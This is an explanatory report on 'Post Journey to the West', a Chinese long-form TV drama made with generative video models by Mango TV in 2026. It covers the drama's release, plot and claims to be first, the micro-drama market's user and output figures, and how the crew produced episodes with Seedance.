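# Post Journey to the West, China's first AI-made long-form television drama

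## What aired on Hunan TV on 31 August 2026

*Post Journey to the West* (*Hou Xiyou Ji*, 后西游记) is a Chinese mythological television drama whose pictures and on-screen performances all come from generative AI models. Mango TV, the streaming platform of Hunan province's state broadcaster, produced it. The first episodes came out on 31 August 2026, at 6 p.m. on Mango TV and at 8 p.m. on the satellite channel Hunan TV. The first season is to have 30 episodes of about 40 minutes each. Press coverage has mostly described the series as China's first AI-generated long-form drama. "Long-form" means that its episodes are of ordinary broadcast length, unlike those of micro-dramas, which people watch on their phones and which usually last a few minutes per episode.

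The series has no settled English title. Zhang and Bai (2026) call it *Beyond Wukong* in *How AI is rewriting China's TV playbook*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, as does Chen (2026) in *China’s first full-length AI drama hits prime time*, written for the Global Times newspaper. Yicai Global's *China’s First AI-Generated Long Drama Makes Prime-Time TV Debut* (2026) uses *Journey to the West: The Sequel*, and TechNode's *China’s first AIGC long-form drama debuts on Mango TV and Hunan TV* (2026) uses *The Later Journey to the West*. "AIGC" stands for AI-generated content.

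### Ten episodes out of thirty

The producers announced the premiere date on 28 August, according to 艾's newspaper report *西游宇宙”更新！“边审边播”版《后西游记》定档* (2026). The first batch had five episodes and was titled "Flower and Fruit Mountain", after the mountain where the story begins. Higher-tier paying members of Mango TV could watch three episodes ahead of everyone else, and ordinary paying members could watch two ahead, according to *全AI生成的《后西游记》今天开播 共30集、每集40分钟* (2026), which the technology site 快科技 published on the morning of the premiere.

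A second batch of five episodes, about a battle with the Heavenly Palace, followed in October. The start date of 4 October comes from DoNews' *国内首部AIGC长剧《后西游记》第一季开播*, a news brief labelled as AI-written and therefore less reliable than the other sources. A newspaper report of 10 October, 紫牛新闻's *《后西游记》收官，AIGC如何赋能东方神话故事？* (2026), confirms that all five had aired by then. Only the second arc had ended, although the report's headline describes *Post Journey to the West* as concluded. The makers told 紫牛新闻 that they had brought the batch forward because viewers kept asking for more.

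As of 9 November, Zhang and Bai counted ten of the 30 episodes as released and expected the rest "this winter", but gave no date for the third batch. The stop-and-start schedule fits rolling review, in which the makers produce, clear and air a series in batches.

So the public had seen about 400 minutes of a planned 1,200. Zhang and Bai open their report by writing that AI can now produce a 30-episode drama with a live-action look in months, where conventional methods would take years. That may well prove true, but two thirds of the episodes were still to come when they wrote it.

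### An old sequel, and a pilgrimage that has yet to start

*Journey to the West* is a sixteenth-century novel about a Buddhist monk who travels from China to India to fetch scriptures. The Monkey King, Sun Wukong, is the strongest of his protectors. Few stories are as familiar to Chinese audiences. 艾 traces its screen history from a 1927 film through the 1961 animation *Havoc in Heaven* to the 1986 television series, which almost every household knows.

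The drama adapts *Hou Xiyou Ji* ("the later journey to the west"), one of the three main sequels to *Journey to the West* and much less famous than the original. An anonymous author wrote the forty-chapter novel around the middle of the seventeenth century, in the late Ming or early Qing dynasty. In the story, people misread the scriptures that the original pilgrims brought back, so a second generation of travellers has to set out again.

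The technology site IT之家 gives the fullest outline of the television plot in *中国首部AIGC长剧《后西游记》定档8月31日开播* (2026). The story opens 1,080 years after Sun Wukong attained sainthood. Parts of the scriptures have gone missing, and the mountain where Sun Wukong was born produces another stone monkey, Sun Xiaosheng. Sun Wukong had struck the names of the mountain's old monkeys out of the Book of Life and Death, the underworld's register of who dies when, so they ought to be safe from death. But ten of these elders vanish at a public celebration. (Zhang and Bai describe them as mysteriously turned to stone, and 紫牛新闻 writes of their suspicious deaths.) Sun Xiaosheng goes to the underworld and then to heaven to find out why they were not protected. Eventually he is to join the monk Tang Banji and two other companions on a second journey west to recover the missing parts of the scriptures.

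The ten episodes in the October batch end before the pilgrimage that gives the novel its title, which is left for the episodes due in winter. In 紫牛新闻's summary, Sun Xiaosheng fights his way up through the underworld and the heavenly armies, then discovers that Sun Wukong arranged the whole ordeal. He inherits the golden headband and goes home to wait for the scripture-seeker.

The drama is a free adaptation of the forty-chapter sequel to *Journey to the West*. IT之家 explains that the writers used the sequel's framework and worked in hints and loose threads from the older novel. Yicai Global calls the drama an original story, which seems to contradict the other sources, but it is comparing the drama with the 1980s television series, which largely followed *Journey to the West*. The plot is new relative to that novel.

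### The channel and the companies

Chinese provinces have their own state broadcasters. Most of a provincial broadcaster's channels stay within the province, but its main channel is broadcast nationwide by satellite. Getting a programme onto such a channel is called *shangxing*, roughly "going up on the satellite". These channels compete nationally, and the reporter 龚 (2026) cites a ratings comparison of 34 satellite channels in *AI剧《桃花潭记》卫视播出遭遇群嘲*. Hunan TV is one of the bigger channels and, as Yicai Global notes, is popular with younger viewers. The series aired in its prime-time drama slot, which starts at 8 p.m. Slots like this usually show dramas with human casts.

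Hunan Broadcasting System, the provincial state broadcaster, owns both Hunan TV and Mango TV, the latter through the publicly listed company Mango Excellent Media. Mango TV's AIGC Innovation Content Center is responsible for the drama, and IT之家 names an outside company, Bojing Culture (伯璟文化), as the production contractor.

The prime-time slot is less impressive because one arm of a broadcaster made the series and another aired it. The parent organisation is also pushing AI production more widely. An independent studio would have had to persuade Hunan TV to choose its AI-generated drama over others. The slot is still scarce and a failure in it would have been very public, so the decision shows that the group has real confidence in its own product, but it is weak evidence of what a rival channel would have paid.

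### Which parts the models generated

A video generation model is a program trained on very large numbers of video clips and their descriptions. The user describes a shot in words, often adding reference pictures of the character and the place, and the model generates a short clip without a camera, set or performer. Most models start with random visual noise and clean it up step by step until the moving picture fits the description. Two attempts at the same shot come out differently, so a crew can generate several, keep one, and edit it together with other clips. The footage for *Post Journey to the West* came from Seedance, the video model of TikTok's creator, ByteDance. 荔枝新闻's *AI长剧正式上星播了后西游记杀入卫视黄金档* (2026) credits Seedance with both the pictures and the characters' acting.

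The faces, gestures and movements on screen are AI-generated, with no human stand-ins, but the voices are human. Chen reports that the crew chose human dubbing over synthetic speech, partly to avoid copyright risks and partly for authenticity. 荔枝新闻 writes that the series has no human actors at any point, which is true only if voice actors do not count as actors.

People also wrote all or nearly all of the script. Li Dongshen, the chief director, said at an event Chen covered that human screenwriters had designed the main storylines, character development and emotional content, while AI helped with the visuals and with "plot optimization". It is unclear how much "plot optimization" covers. Human teams also did the core art design. They had a historical adviser to check the images, according to 艾, and they drew on old paintings. 紫牛新闻 gives the example of the moon goddess's dress, which follows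 the robes in well-known paintings of Tang dynasty court ladies. Editors then cut the generated clips into scenes, while directors and artists checked for images that looked artificial or distorted.

Ren Xu, who runs the AIGC center at Mango TV, told Zhang and Bai, "Humans lead. AI executes." Ren and Li both have a reason to stress the human share, because audiences and actors are uneasy about AI replacing people, while the publicity had a reason to stress the AI. The 快科技 report does both. Its headline calls the series "entirely AI-generated", but its first sentence says only that the production made deep use of AI techniques throughout. "Entirely" is accurate for the pictures and the visible performances, but the first sentence better describes the drama as a whole.

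### How much of "first" holds up

Sources differ on what the series was the first to do. The broadest claim is that it is China's first AI-generated long-form drama. IT之家 printed that on 29 August with the qualifier "reportedly". By November the qualifier was gone, and Zhang and Bai state the claim as fact. TechNode is more careful, saying the series is "billed as" the first AI-generated long-form drama to reach a satellite-television audience. 荔枝新闻, the news service of Jiangsu's provincial broadcaster, makes a still narrower claim, calling it the first AI long drama in a satellite channel's prime-time slot.

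Other channels had aired AI-generated dramas before the Hunan premiere. On 30 July, 中国科技网's *AI剧集频登电视“大屏”，释放什么信号* (2026) listed three examples. Dragon TV in Shanghai had shown *太阳坠落之时* (roughly, "When the Sun Falls"), a short drama that used AI at every stage of production. Zhejiang TV had shown *中国传说·白蛇*, a version of the White Snake legend. Anhui TV had begun showing *The Tale of Peach Blossom Pool* (桃花潭记) on 22 July.

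The Anhui series has the strongest competing claim. It is a complete costume drama of 20 episodes, each about ten minutes long. Set in the Ming dynasty, it follows an imperial guard who goes undercover at a paper mill and ends up defending the state and the craft of papermaking alongside a woman who works there. According to 第一财经's *安徽卫视开播AI短剧，网友热议* (2026), AI was used throughout the production, and the opening titles carried the words "AI-made" and "AIGC director". The series had been available since 4 July on Yangshipin, the national broadcaster's video app, as 羊城晚报's *安徽卫视播AI剧，明确标注AI制作，网友：太超前了* (2026) reported.

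It too was called a first, though these claims depend on how narrowly the category is defined. 龚 called it the first complete AI "mid-length" drama on a provincial satellite channel, and 第一财经 called it the first all-AI mid-length drama on a heritage theme with an online distribution licence. *AI剧上星安徽卫视*, a self-published post by 荧幕万象存档 (2026), called it the first AI drama on any satellite channel, but the Shanghai and Zhejiang broadcasts rule that out.

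Prime time does not distinguish the Hunan series from the Anhui one as clearly as 荔枝新闻's wording suggests. The same post by 荧幕万象存档 says *The Tale of Peach Blossom Pool* aired nightly at 9:50 p.m. and calls that prime time. The source is weak, and the label is generous because Hunan TV's drama slot starts nearly two hours earlier. Still, under a loose definition, an AI-generated series had already aired in prime time in July.

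The two differ in episode length. The Anhui production's ten-minute episodes fall well under the 20-minute limit for a micro-drama, whatever the trade means by "mid-length", and 龚 points out that satellite channels already routinely showed series with short episodes. The terms for length were used loosely here too. Huang Yongjun, a media professor at Chongqing Normal University, told 中国科技网 that the Anhui broadcast had shown AI-generated "long content" to be technically fit for television. By that usage, a long AI drama had aired before Hunan TV's. The Anhui production was also a companion piece to *种墨园*, a 34-episode drama about the present day, whereas *Post Journey to the West* had to fill an ordinary drama slot by itself with ordinary-length episodes.

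The streaming platform iQIYI had already released a licensed AI-made film on 23 July. At about an hour, it was longer than one of the Hunan episodes, but because it was a film, it does not affect a claim about series.

*Post Journey to the West* can still be called the first AI-generated series with episodes of about 40 minutes to air in the prime-time drama slot of a Chinese provincial satellite channel. It may also have been China's first AI-made long-form drama of any kind, including online releases, but neither IT之家 nor Zhang and Bai explain how anyone checked this, and so many AI-made series now appear online that an obscure predecessor would be easy to miss. The amount of footage was not new on the opening night either, since five 40-minute episodes total 200 minutes, the same as Anhui TV's twenty 10-minute episodes. The Hunan series exceeded that total only with the October batch.

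## The micro-drama market and what "800 million users" counts

On 17 September 2026, two and a half weeks after the premiere of *Post Journey to the West*, Wang Xiaoliang told a press conference in Beijing that China's micro-dramas had more than 800 million users. Wang heads the online programmes department of the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), the country's broadcasting regulator. According to 中国网's official report of the briefing (2026), the market passed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in 2025, and 430,000 micro-dramas came out between January and August 2026, 13 times as many as in all of 2025. More than 90% of those 430,000 were AI dramas.

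The Hunan series is not part of this market because its episodes run about twice the 20-minute limit given in Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026). Its viewers are among the 800 million only if they also watch micro-dramas, as many surely do.

The 800 million also includes viewers of micro-dramas with human casts. The 90% is a share of titles, regardless of how many people watch each one, so multiplying it by 800 million doesn't give the audience for AI dramas. DataEye, a firm that tracks the trade, separately estimated the Chinese audience for AI titles at over 600 million in the first half of 2026, according to 中新经纬's *AI短剧国内用户破6亿* (2026).

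### Who counts as a user

None of the official reports of the briefing defines "user." A user could be someone who watches every evening or someone who once let a clip play. Other counts give some idea of what the regulator's number could mean.

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body, surveys internet use twice a year and published its latest micro-drama estimate in *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The data firm QuestMobile tracks app use instead, and 杨 (2026) reported its results in *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告*. The NRTA gave a new figure in October, which 杨 (2026) reported from state television in *广电总局：中国微短剧用户规模达8.5亿，月活用户超过6亿*. Yicai Global's *China's Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026) cites an earlier one from a press conference in February. Fu's *Operation and Management of Micro Short Drama Platform*, a business-school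 paper, gives a total for 2024, and Cheung's *Data Drop* gives a 2026 forecast from the market research firm eMarketer.

| Period | Users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 662 million | Fu |
| December 2025 | 664 million | Survey by CNNIC |
| 2025 | nearly 700 million | NRTA, in Yicai Global |
| May 2026 | 851 million | QuestMobile, in 杨 |
| September 2026 | over 800 million | NRTA, in 中国网 |
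| October 2026 | 850 million, of whom over 600 million are active monthly | NRTA, in 杨 |
| 2026 | 354 million | eMarketer forecast, in Cheung |

The usual figure for June 2024 is 576 million. Read from there to October 2026, the official numbers describe an audience that grew by almost half in a little over two years. That is probably too simple. The total for 2024 and CNNIC's for the end of 2025 are almost the same, which suggests that growth had nearly stopped by then, at least as surveys measure it. A gain of roughly 190 million in the following ten months would be odd, and a change in the method of counting would explain much of it. October's 850 million is very close to QuestMobile's 851 million, so the NRTA may simply have adopted that count or a similar one, although the October report as 杨 tells it names no source. (The 50 million between September and October need not mean anything,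 since 850 million is also "over 800 million".)

QuestMobile's total of 851 million may still count some people twice. 199IT's *QuestMobile：2026年5月国内短剧去重用户规模达8.51亿* (2026) explains that the firm removed duplicates across three channels: stand-alone apps, with 402 million users; mini-programs in the messaging app WeChat, with 508 million; and mini-programs in Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with 14 million. A mini-program is a small app that runs inside a bigger one, with nothing to install. The three figures add up to 924 million, so the firm removed only 73 million duplicates. That is a small overlap in a country where nearly everyone with a smartphone has WeChat.

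Device counts are known to exceed counts of people. 艾瑞咨询's *2026H1中国移动互联网流量半年报告* (2026) found 1.472 billion devices active on China's mobile internet in June 2026, while CNNIC had counted 1.125 billion internet users six months earlier, or about 1.3 devices per person. If QuestMobile's total were inflated to the same degree, the true number of people would be around 650 million, which would be consistent with both the survey and the NRTA's monthly figure. This is only an illustration, because QuestMobile may already correct for the problem.

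By late November, the state broadcaster's finance channel (央视财经) was calling the 850 million a "cumulative" total in *用户规模突破8.5亿！千亿新赛道爆发，带火“一座城* (2026). If the total is cumulative, it includes people who tried a micro-drama and never came back, and it can only rise. The monthly figure of over 600 million is then the better guide to the size of the audience. eMarketer's forecast is far lower still, at nearly a third of internet users, with growth slowing from 4.4% in 2026 to 2.5% in 2030. A stricter definition of a viewer could explain the gap.

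The figure of "800 million users" is defensible as a loose measure of reach, but it is probably about a quarter too high as a count of regular micro-drama viewers.

### 1,770 new titles a day

The output figures are easier to check. The 430,000 releases from January to August 2026 average about 1,770 a day over 243 days. The 2025 total was 33,000, or about 90 a day, so 430,000 is indeed 13 times the 2025 total. In October, according to 杨, the NRTA reported 490,000 releases for the first nine months and again called this 13 times the 2025 total, but it is nearly 15 times. Somebody seems to have updated the total but not the multiple. Both comparisons also measure part of 2026 against all of 2025. At the pace of the first eight months, 2026 would end with about 645,000 titles, almost 20 times the number for 2025.

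The AI share is harder to establish. In July the China Netcasting Services Association, the industry's official association, reported 239,000 new micro-dramas for the second quarter. 中国新闻网's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) adds that live-action dramas rose from about a tenth of the market in the first quarter to nearly 40% in the second. If that means nearly 40% of titles, more than 90,000 live-action dramas came out between April and June. Even if AI had produced every title in the other five months, its share for January to August would then be below 80%, not above 90%. The two official statements are consistent only if the association's "market share" refers to something else, such as viewing or revenue. In that case live-action dramas would have a far larger share of the audience than of titles.

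The limited revenue data supports this. 中新经纬 cites DataEye's estimate that AI short dramas could bring in 40 billion yuan in 2026. In *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, 张, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) at Peking University expected the whole micro-drama market to reach 200 billion yuan that year. On those two forecasts, AI dramas would make up nine tenths of the releases and a fifth of the revenue. The two sources may define the market differently, but even if the market stayed at its 2025 size of 100 billion yuan, the AI share of revenue would be only two fifths.

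Far fewer long-form dramas are made. *China's micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (Chen, 2026) reports that producers filed plans for 801 television and online dramas with the regulator in the first eight months of 2026, a third more than a year earlier. That is one planned long drama for about every 540 micro-dramas. The regulator does not regard most of the 430,000 micro-dramas as an achievement. It had taken down 68,000 micro-dramas by September, and *China strengthens oversight as AI fuels micro-drama boom* (高, 2026) reports that the regulator's target for the year is 1,000 high-quality ones.

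### How viewers find micro-dramas, and who pays

Most people come across micro-dramas in an app rather than looking for a particular one. Whether they keep watching an episode or swipe it away helps the app decide what to show them and others next. 张 and colleagues trace the format to this arrangement, in which people watch on phones in spare minutes, algorithms distribute the episodes, and data on viewers' responses comes back quickly. These conditions favor upright video with short, emotionally intense episodes, which producers make cheaply and revise constantly.

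The largest app is Hongguo, which ByteDance owns along with Douyin and Seedance. It had 356 million monthly users in May 2026, up 79% from a year earlier, according to 杨. Another 472 million people came across micro-drama content in the ordinary feeds of Douyin and its rival Kuaishou. Tencent, which owns WeChat, has been catching up with a mini-program that had 143 million monthly users in August, 钛媒体's *绿泡泡狂飙、AI剧起量* (2026) reports.

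Advertisers pay for much of this. In the older model, viewers got a few episodes free and then paid to unlock the rest. Hongguo shows its dramas free and sells advertising. Fu points out that this makes it easier to start watching, and QuestMobile credits it with the apps' rapid growth. Brands and places also sponsor titles or appear in them. 央视财经 describes a micro-drama about local crafts in Shaoxing that passed 200 million plays and drew visitors to the streets where the crew had filmed it. A market of 100 billion yuan comes to only about 140 yuan ($20) a year for each of the nearly 700 million users the NRTA counted for 2025, so a producer needs either a very large audience or very low costs.

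Users of micro-drama apps spent an average of 26.9 hours in them in May 2026. That is about 52 minutes a day, roughly the length of an ordinary television episode. They opened the apps an average of 126 times that month, for about 13 minutes a visit.

### How few AI titles become hits

Reports on the boom often add that almost none of the AI titles find a large audience. According to the magazine China Newsweek, in *国内第一部AI长剧导演回应* (2026), AI dramas made up more than 95% of new micro-dramas around the time Mango TV was considering its series, and under 0.2% of them had passed 100 million plays. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1%. The magazine names no source for its number, and the origin remains unclear. The number is best treated as an unverified industry claim, though nobody in the industry seems to dispute that hits are rare.

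Even if the 0.2% success rate is accurate, it is less bleak than it sounds. If 90% of the 430,000 titles were made with AI, that is 387,000 titles, and 0.2% of them would be about 770 hits in eight months. At the same rate, all the titles released in 2025 would have produced 66. When output grows 13-fold and the time people have to watch does not keep pace, the success rate has to fall, whatever happens to quality. Many of the titles were also made for very little money, so the overall rate is a poor guide to the chances of a carefully made one.

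A hundred million plays also takes far fewer than a hundred million viewers if a platform adds up the plays of every episode. A micro-drama with 80 episodes would reach that total with 1.25 million people watching to the end. 杨 lists the five most-played releases of January to May 2026, with between 290 million and 527 million plays each, and notes that viewing is concentrating on the top titles.

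One cause of the low rate may be that makers of AI dramas choose the wrong subjects. QuestMobile found that fantasy attracted 82% of the audience for AI short dramas, against 35% of the audience for short dramas in general. Yet more than 60% of AI titles had realistic subjects, according to the industry association's review in 中国新闻网, and most of those that imitated live action copied what was already popular in dramas with human casts. The two sources measure different things, but together they suggest that viewers want AI dramas to show things a camera cannot film, while producers mostly use AI to make conventional dramas more cheaply. A story about a stone monkey fighting its way through heaven fits what viewers seem to want.

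### Why Mango TV went long

Li Dongshen, the chief director, had made well-regarded documentaries, including *Hexi Corridor* (河西走廊), before making a first documentary with AI in 2025. Li told China Newsweek that video models improved so much in early 2026 that a drama became feasible. Li sent a proposal to the Hunan broadcaster and a letter to the leadership of Mango TV, arguing for a long series. The magazine dates the letter to three months before the premiere, which is hard to reconcile with Li's account of sending the proposal in March and getting approval in May. Ren Xu of Mango TV says approval came in April.

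In the letter, Li wrote more about the industry than about this series. If everyone spent the next two or three years on quick, cheap productions, Li argued, people would badly underestimate what AI could do for film and television, so someone had to make a few long series and work out a standard way of producing them. Li also thought that short dramas put a low limit on what the models and organised production could achieve, and that there was little point in adding another to the many already on the market. *Journey to the West* seemed a safe subject because screen versions had rarely failed and audiences were used to loose adaptations.

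Some of this is persuasive, because a method for keeping characters and places consistent over 30 long episodes is worth more to a broadcaster than another three-minute hit, and nobody develops such a method without attempting something long. Li also reports telling the platform from the start that the project was "strategic" and certain to lift the share price, an argument unrelated to viewers. Li told the magazine that AI's greatest value is speed, since public moods change faster than a conventional drama can reach the screen. That is a good reason to use AI, but not to make 30 episodes of 40 minutes, because a micro-drama can follow the public mood even more closely.

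Ren gives more commercial reasons. In 钛媒体's *AI长剧进入剧场化时代，芒果TV野心不止《后西游记》*, Ren says that Mango TV did not want to turn out short content in bulk because, however much it made, it would struggle to beat the platforms already ahead. One of them, Hongguo, has more than 350 million monthly users and is part of the company that makes the video model. Rival platforms were also offering AI producers cash and free computing. Ren did not expect these offers to last, but Mango TV would have had to match them in the meantime.

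Unlike most of its rivals, Mango TV had a national satellite channel under the same parent and people who had spent their careers on long dramas. Ren herself came from long drama. She points out that small teams and even individuals now make AI clips that everyone shares, but that these mostly last a few minutes. Telling a long story still takes writers and directors who know how to build one. The NRTA's package of 21 measures also created an opening by allowing rolling review. Ren describes the project as a test of whether a 30-episode AI series was possible, whether it could run on the streaming platform and the television channel together, and what sort of content would stand out.

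Li and Ren gave these explanations in September, after the first batch had attracted a great deal of attention, and people tend to remember their reasons as clearer than they were. Ren is fairly frank about the doubts, though. The team did not know whether the pictures would stay consistent over such long episodes, how viewers would respond, or what the show would earn, and the budget was at the top end for a micro-drama at the time. She and Li joked during production that the market might not notice, which fits poorly with Li's certainty about the share price.

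### The case for staying short

However, a micro-drama studio that makes twenty cheap series can watch the data, drop the failures and put its money behind the one that catches on. 张 and colleagues describe this as the industry's normal method, and it is a sensible way to handle risk when the hit rate is as low as the one reported. A producer who puts the same effort into one long series has a single chance. Rolling review reduces that risk somewhat, because the makers of *Post Journey to the West* can respond to viewers between batches, but they can hardly replace the hero or the premise after ten episodes.

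Short productions also suit a technology that changes every few months, because a micro-drama can be finished before the next model comes out. Mango TV started on Seedance 2.0 and was still working when version 2.5 arrived. Ren concedes that material from the two versions differs visibly in quality. A series made over most of a year is likely to look older at the beginning than at the end, and its flaws are on screen for much longer, often on a television instead of a phone.

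Series with episodes of three to 20 minutes were a middle option. They count as micro-dramas but leave room for a plot, and live-action producers were already using that length for costly genres such as costume drama and fantasy, according to 中国新闻网. Anhui TV's *The Tale of Peach Blossom Pool* had episodes of this length.

Chinese audiences still watch long-form video, and the belief that they have given up on it is the weakest part of the case for short dramas. CNNIC found that 730 million people in China watched long-form video online in December 2025, against 664 million for micro-dramas. Long-video users averaged 22.9 hours a month, not far below what the micro-drama apps reached the following May, and total viewing time for long video was still growing. So there was demand for long drama, and a newcomer had a better chance of being noticed among a few hundred new series a year than among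 several hundred thousand. But those viewers were used to human actors and conventional budgets, and they would compare an AI series with dramas made that way rather than with the clips on Hongguo.

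## How the episodes were made

To bear comparison with ordinary dramas, a 40-minute episode has to look continuous, and Sun Xiaosheng has to be recognizably the same monkey throughout. But the video model could make only a few seconds at a time. ByteDance had released the model, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026, shortly before Mango TV began work on *Post Journey to the West*. The company's technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives the length of a clip as four to 15 seconds. Even if every clip had run for 15 seconds and the crew had used all of it, an episode would have needed 160 clips and the season 4,800.

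### Script and designs

Li Dongshen was both chief director and screenwriter. Li told 余 (2026), in *专访《后西游记》导演李东珅*, that text models were not yet very good at writing scripts, but did not expect scriptwriting to remain solely a human job for long. The story changed a good deal during development. Its main villain was the Bull Demon King in an early version and later became the Macaque King. Li told the Beijing News reporter 杨 (2026), in *《后西游记》立项到播出仅3个月，导演：会根据观众反馈调整剧情*, that there was still no complete script for the 30 episodes when the series premiered. Li presents this as an advantage because viewers can influence what comes next, but it also meant that nobody could design the later episodes in advance.

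China Newsweek describes the production process in *超百人的剧组，大规模“消失”* (2026). The directors and writers told the art team what a scene needed, and the art team made pictures of the characters and places. The generation team then divided the scene into shots and ran the video model, and editors assembled the clips. Li set each task and approved the results. The crew of about a hundred people worked on several batches of material at once, out of script order.

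Li wanted the monkeys to look like real animals. Earlier productions had used computer animation or actors in makeup because, in Li's view, they could not do better. The art team still exaggerated some features. It gave the young Sun Xiaosheng large eyes, and it gave a popular fat little monkey a large mouth as well. The old ape Tongbi walks with a stoop, as monkeys do, but the crew had to specify in its instructions that Sun Xiaosheng should not stoop too much, because the hero needed to look alert.

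The gods had to look traditional to viewers. According to 紫牛新闻, the four Heavenly Kings come from the murals of Fahai Temple, and the moon goddess's rabbit, here a teenage girl, wears robes based on a famous scroll painting. Some of the places are much stranger. Heaven is shaped like a human body, with 24 levels that rise like a spine to a seat of the mind near the heart. The dead reach the underworld through a lake whose surface reflects the living world. The crew needed pictures because a video model would be unlikely to produce the same heaven twice from a one-sentence description.

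### Why a stored picture keeps a face the same

If the crew had described Sun Xiaosheng only in words, as a young stone monkey with large eyes who stands up straight, his face would have changed from clip to clip. Countless faces fit that description, and the model starts every clip from new random noise. Each clip *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution *p*(*x* | *t*), where *t* is the text, and two draws have only *t* in common. Adding a reference picture *r* changes the distribution to *p*(*x* | *t*, *r*). This greatly narrows the range of likely results, because most faces that fit the words do not fit the picture. No information needs to pass between clips, since they resemble each other by each resembling the same picture.

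ByteDance has not disclosed how Seedance does this. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In similar published models, an encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers that the model uses at every step as it removes the noise.

According to ByteDance's documentation, Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with the text. A scene with two characters uses all nine images if each character is shown from the front, from the side and in close-up, and the location is shown in three views. Any additional character would have to share an image.

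The company also tested "reference alignment", which it defines as how closely the generated content matches the reference. It found the model good at reproducing a subject's appearance and voice but weaker at keeping several subjects consistent at once. In a related test, evaluators gave the model a picture to animate and graded how faithfully it preserved that picture. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.31 out of 5, which was higher than the five competing and older models but the lowest of its own six scores on that task. Because ByteDance was grading its own product, the weaknesses it admits are more informative than the rankings.

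### 109 characters, then 340

The approved designs went into Lumecreate, Mango TV's production platform, where everyone on the crew could find them and attach them to a shot. The platform's staff call the designs assets. Li told Yang that the word meant little to a director, who saw them simply as pictures of ideas.

By 杨's account, the series had 109 character assets and 143 scene assets at the start of September. On 9 November, Zhang and Bai put the numbers at 340 and 285, about three times as many characters and twice as many scenes. (紫牛新闻 still gave 109 and 143 for the whole drama on 10 October, which looks like an old press figure.) Some of the growth may come from a change in counting, for instance if each costume or age of a character gets its own entry. Some surely comes from the story. When 杨 asked about the 109 characters, Li mentioned the underworld and heaven first, then the pilgrims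 and the people they meet on the road.

Mango TV expects to save time by reusing assets. Ren Xu told Zhang and Bai that the assets would be used in the remaining episodes and perhaps a second season. Wang Xinying, a deputy manager at Mango TV, said in China Newsweek that the later episodes would go faster because the first five had already settled all the characters, props and places. But if the counting method stayed the same, the November figures include 231 characters and 142 scenes added since September, which does not fit her claim. Scenery is hard to reuse in a pilgrimage story because the travelers keep moving to new places. Reuse should save a lot of time on the few heroes who appear in every episode, but little on the demons who appear only briefly.

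### Instructing the model, and throwing most of it away

A shot instruction is much longer than a sentence. ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch text for Seedance 2.5, includes an example for a Peking opera scene. The instruction assigns one picture to each of three performers and another to the stage, divides 20 seconds into three parts, and specifies the camera position and every performer's actions in each part. The crew keeps its own instructions secret. When an interviewer for Tencent Technology's *对话中国首部AI长剧导演* (2026) asked how Li's way of writing instructions had changed during production, Li refused to answer and called it the core of a director's competitive advantage.

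It is hard to describe in words where five characters stand, so Seedance 2.5 also accepts a "clay render", a rough animation with plain gray 3D figures that fixes the poses, paths and camera angles. Ordinary pictures supply the faces and materials. Lumecreate has separate controls for movement and lighting, and a tool called the "4D director's desk", whose name suggests a similar way of planning a shot in space and time.

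ByteDance advertises that the new model can tell a small story, with a beginning, a turn and an end, in a single 30-second clip. The crew instead put only one to three shots into each 30-second clip. Huang Dou, a member of the production team, told 刘 (2026), in *90万一集的AI长剧，凭什么让芒果市值五天暴涨133亿*, that the scenery ends up in the wrong place more often as clips get longer and contain more shots. Using few shots also left spare footage at both ends of each shot, so the editors could choose where to cut.

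The crew broke long or complicated action down further. Li told Tencent Technology that they split a complex scene into many small tasks, gave them to different people, generated the parts separately and then combined them. If one part came out distorted, they had to redo only that part.

The team could not produce some shots despite repeated attempts. For a wide shot of the monkeys on their mountain, the director wanted the smeared slow motion of Wong Kar-wai's films. After several failures, the team instead used a close-up of the main character with the sun and moon turning in the background. Huang Dou thinks the replacement suits a myth better. This may be right, but people usually prefer the version they managed to make. The case contradicts Li's claim to 余 that AI could now produce any scene and that human imagination lagged behind it.

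The crew calls repeatedly generating the same shot "drawing cards", after the random draws in mobile games. According to Liu, a major fight could take about 60 minutes of generated footage for each finished minute. At 30 seconds a clip, that is 120 clips. At that rate, Tongbi's three-minute revenge fight in the third episode would have needed 360.

ByteDance's test results help explain such a ratio. When evaluators rated how well Seedance 2.0's clips followed instructions, they found about 85% at least usable but gave only 8% the top mark. A crew that insisted on the top mark would have to generate about 12 clips to get one. If it then kept six seconds out of 30, it would have generated about 60 times the footage it used. The crew's real standards may have been different, and fights are harder than most of what ByteDance tested, but the calculation shows that a crew can have a wasteful ratio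 even with a good model. The ratio may not apply to quiet scenes, for which nobody has given a figure. Since each attempt costs money, the team began to give every scene a computing quota and limit repeat attempts.

Much of the directing consists of choosing among the clips. Li told 余 that the model often produced expressions and gestures nobody had planned, and that the good ones stayed in. The favorite shot of Lu Haibo, Mango TV's chief technology officer, shows the old ape carrying the newborn Sun Xiaosheng down a muddy slope in heavy rain. Because both arms are full, the ape slides down on its body and struggles up without letting go.

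### Turning clips into an episode

A good clip still needs work before broadcast. The mouth may not match the words, the picture may be too coarse, and small faults may appear in the middle of a movement. Lumecreate has tools for fixing these problems as well as for generating clips. Zhang and Bai count more than 40 image and video models and over 80 functions on the platform. Most of the general-purpose models come from other Chinese companies, and Mango TV has built more than ten specialized ones for elements such as costumes, characters and sets. Mango TV's rivals iQIYI and Tencent Video also have their own production platforms.

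The editors cut the clips together first for sense and rhythm, partly to make up for a weakness in the model. Ren told Zhang and Bai that the model handled emotion badly, so the crew had broken long shots into shorter pieces, which the editors then had to make flow.

The episodes needed lip-syncing because human actors recorded the voices. Seedance generates speech together with the picture and matches the mouth movements to that speech. A human actor will say the line at a different speed, so a lip-matching tool has to redraw the mouth to fit the recording. ByteDance reports that its model still makes lip-sync errors when several people speak in one scene, which is common in dramas.

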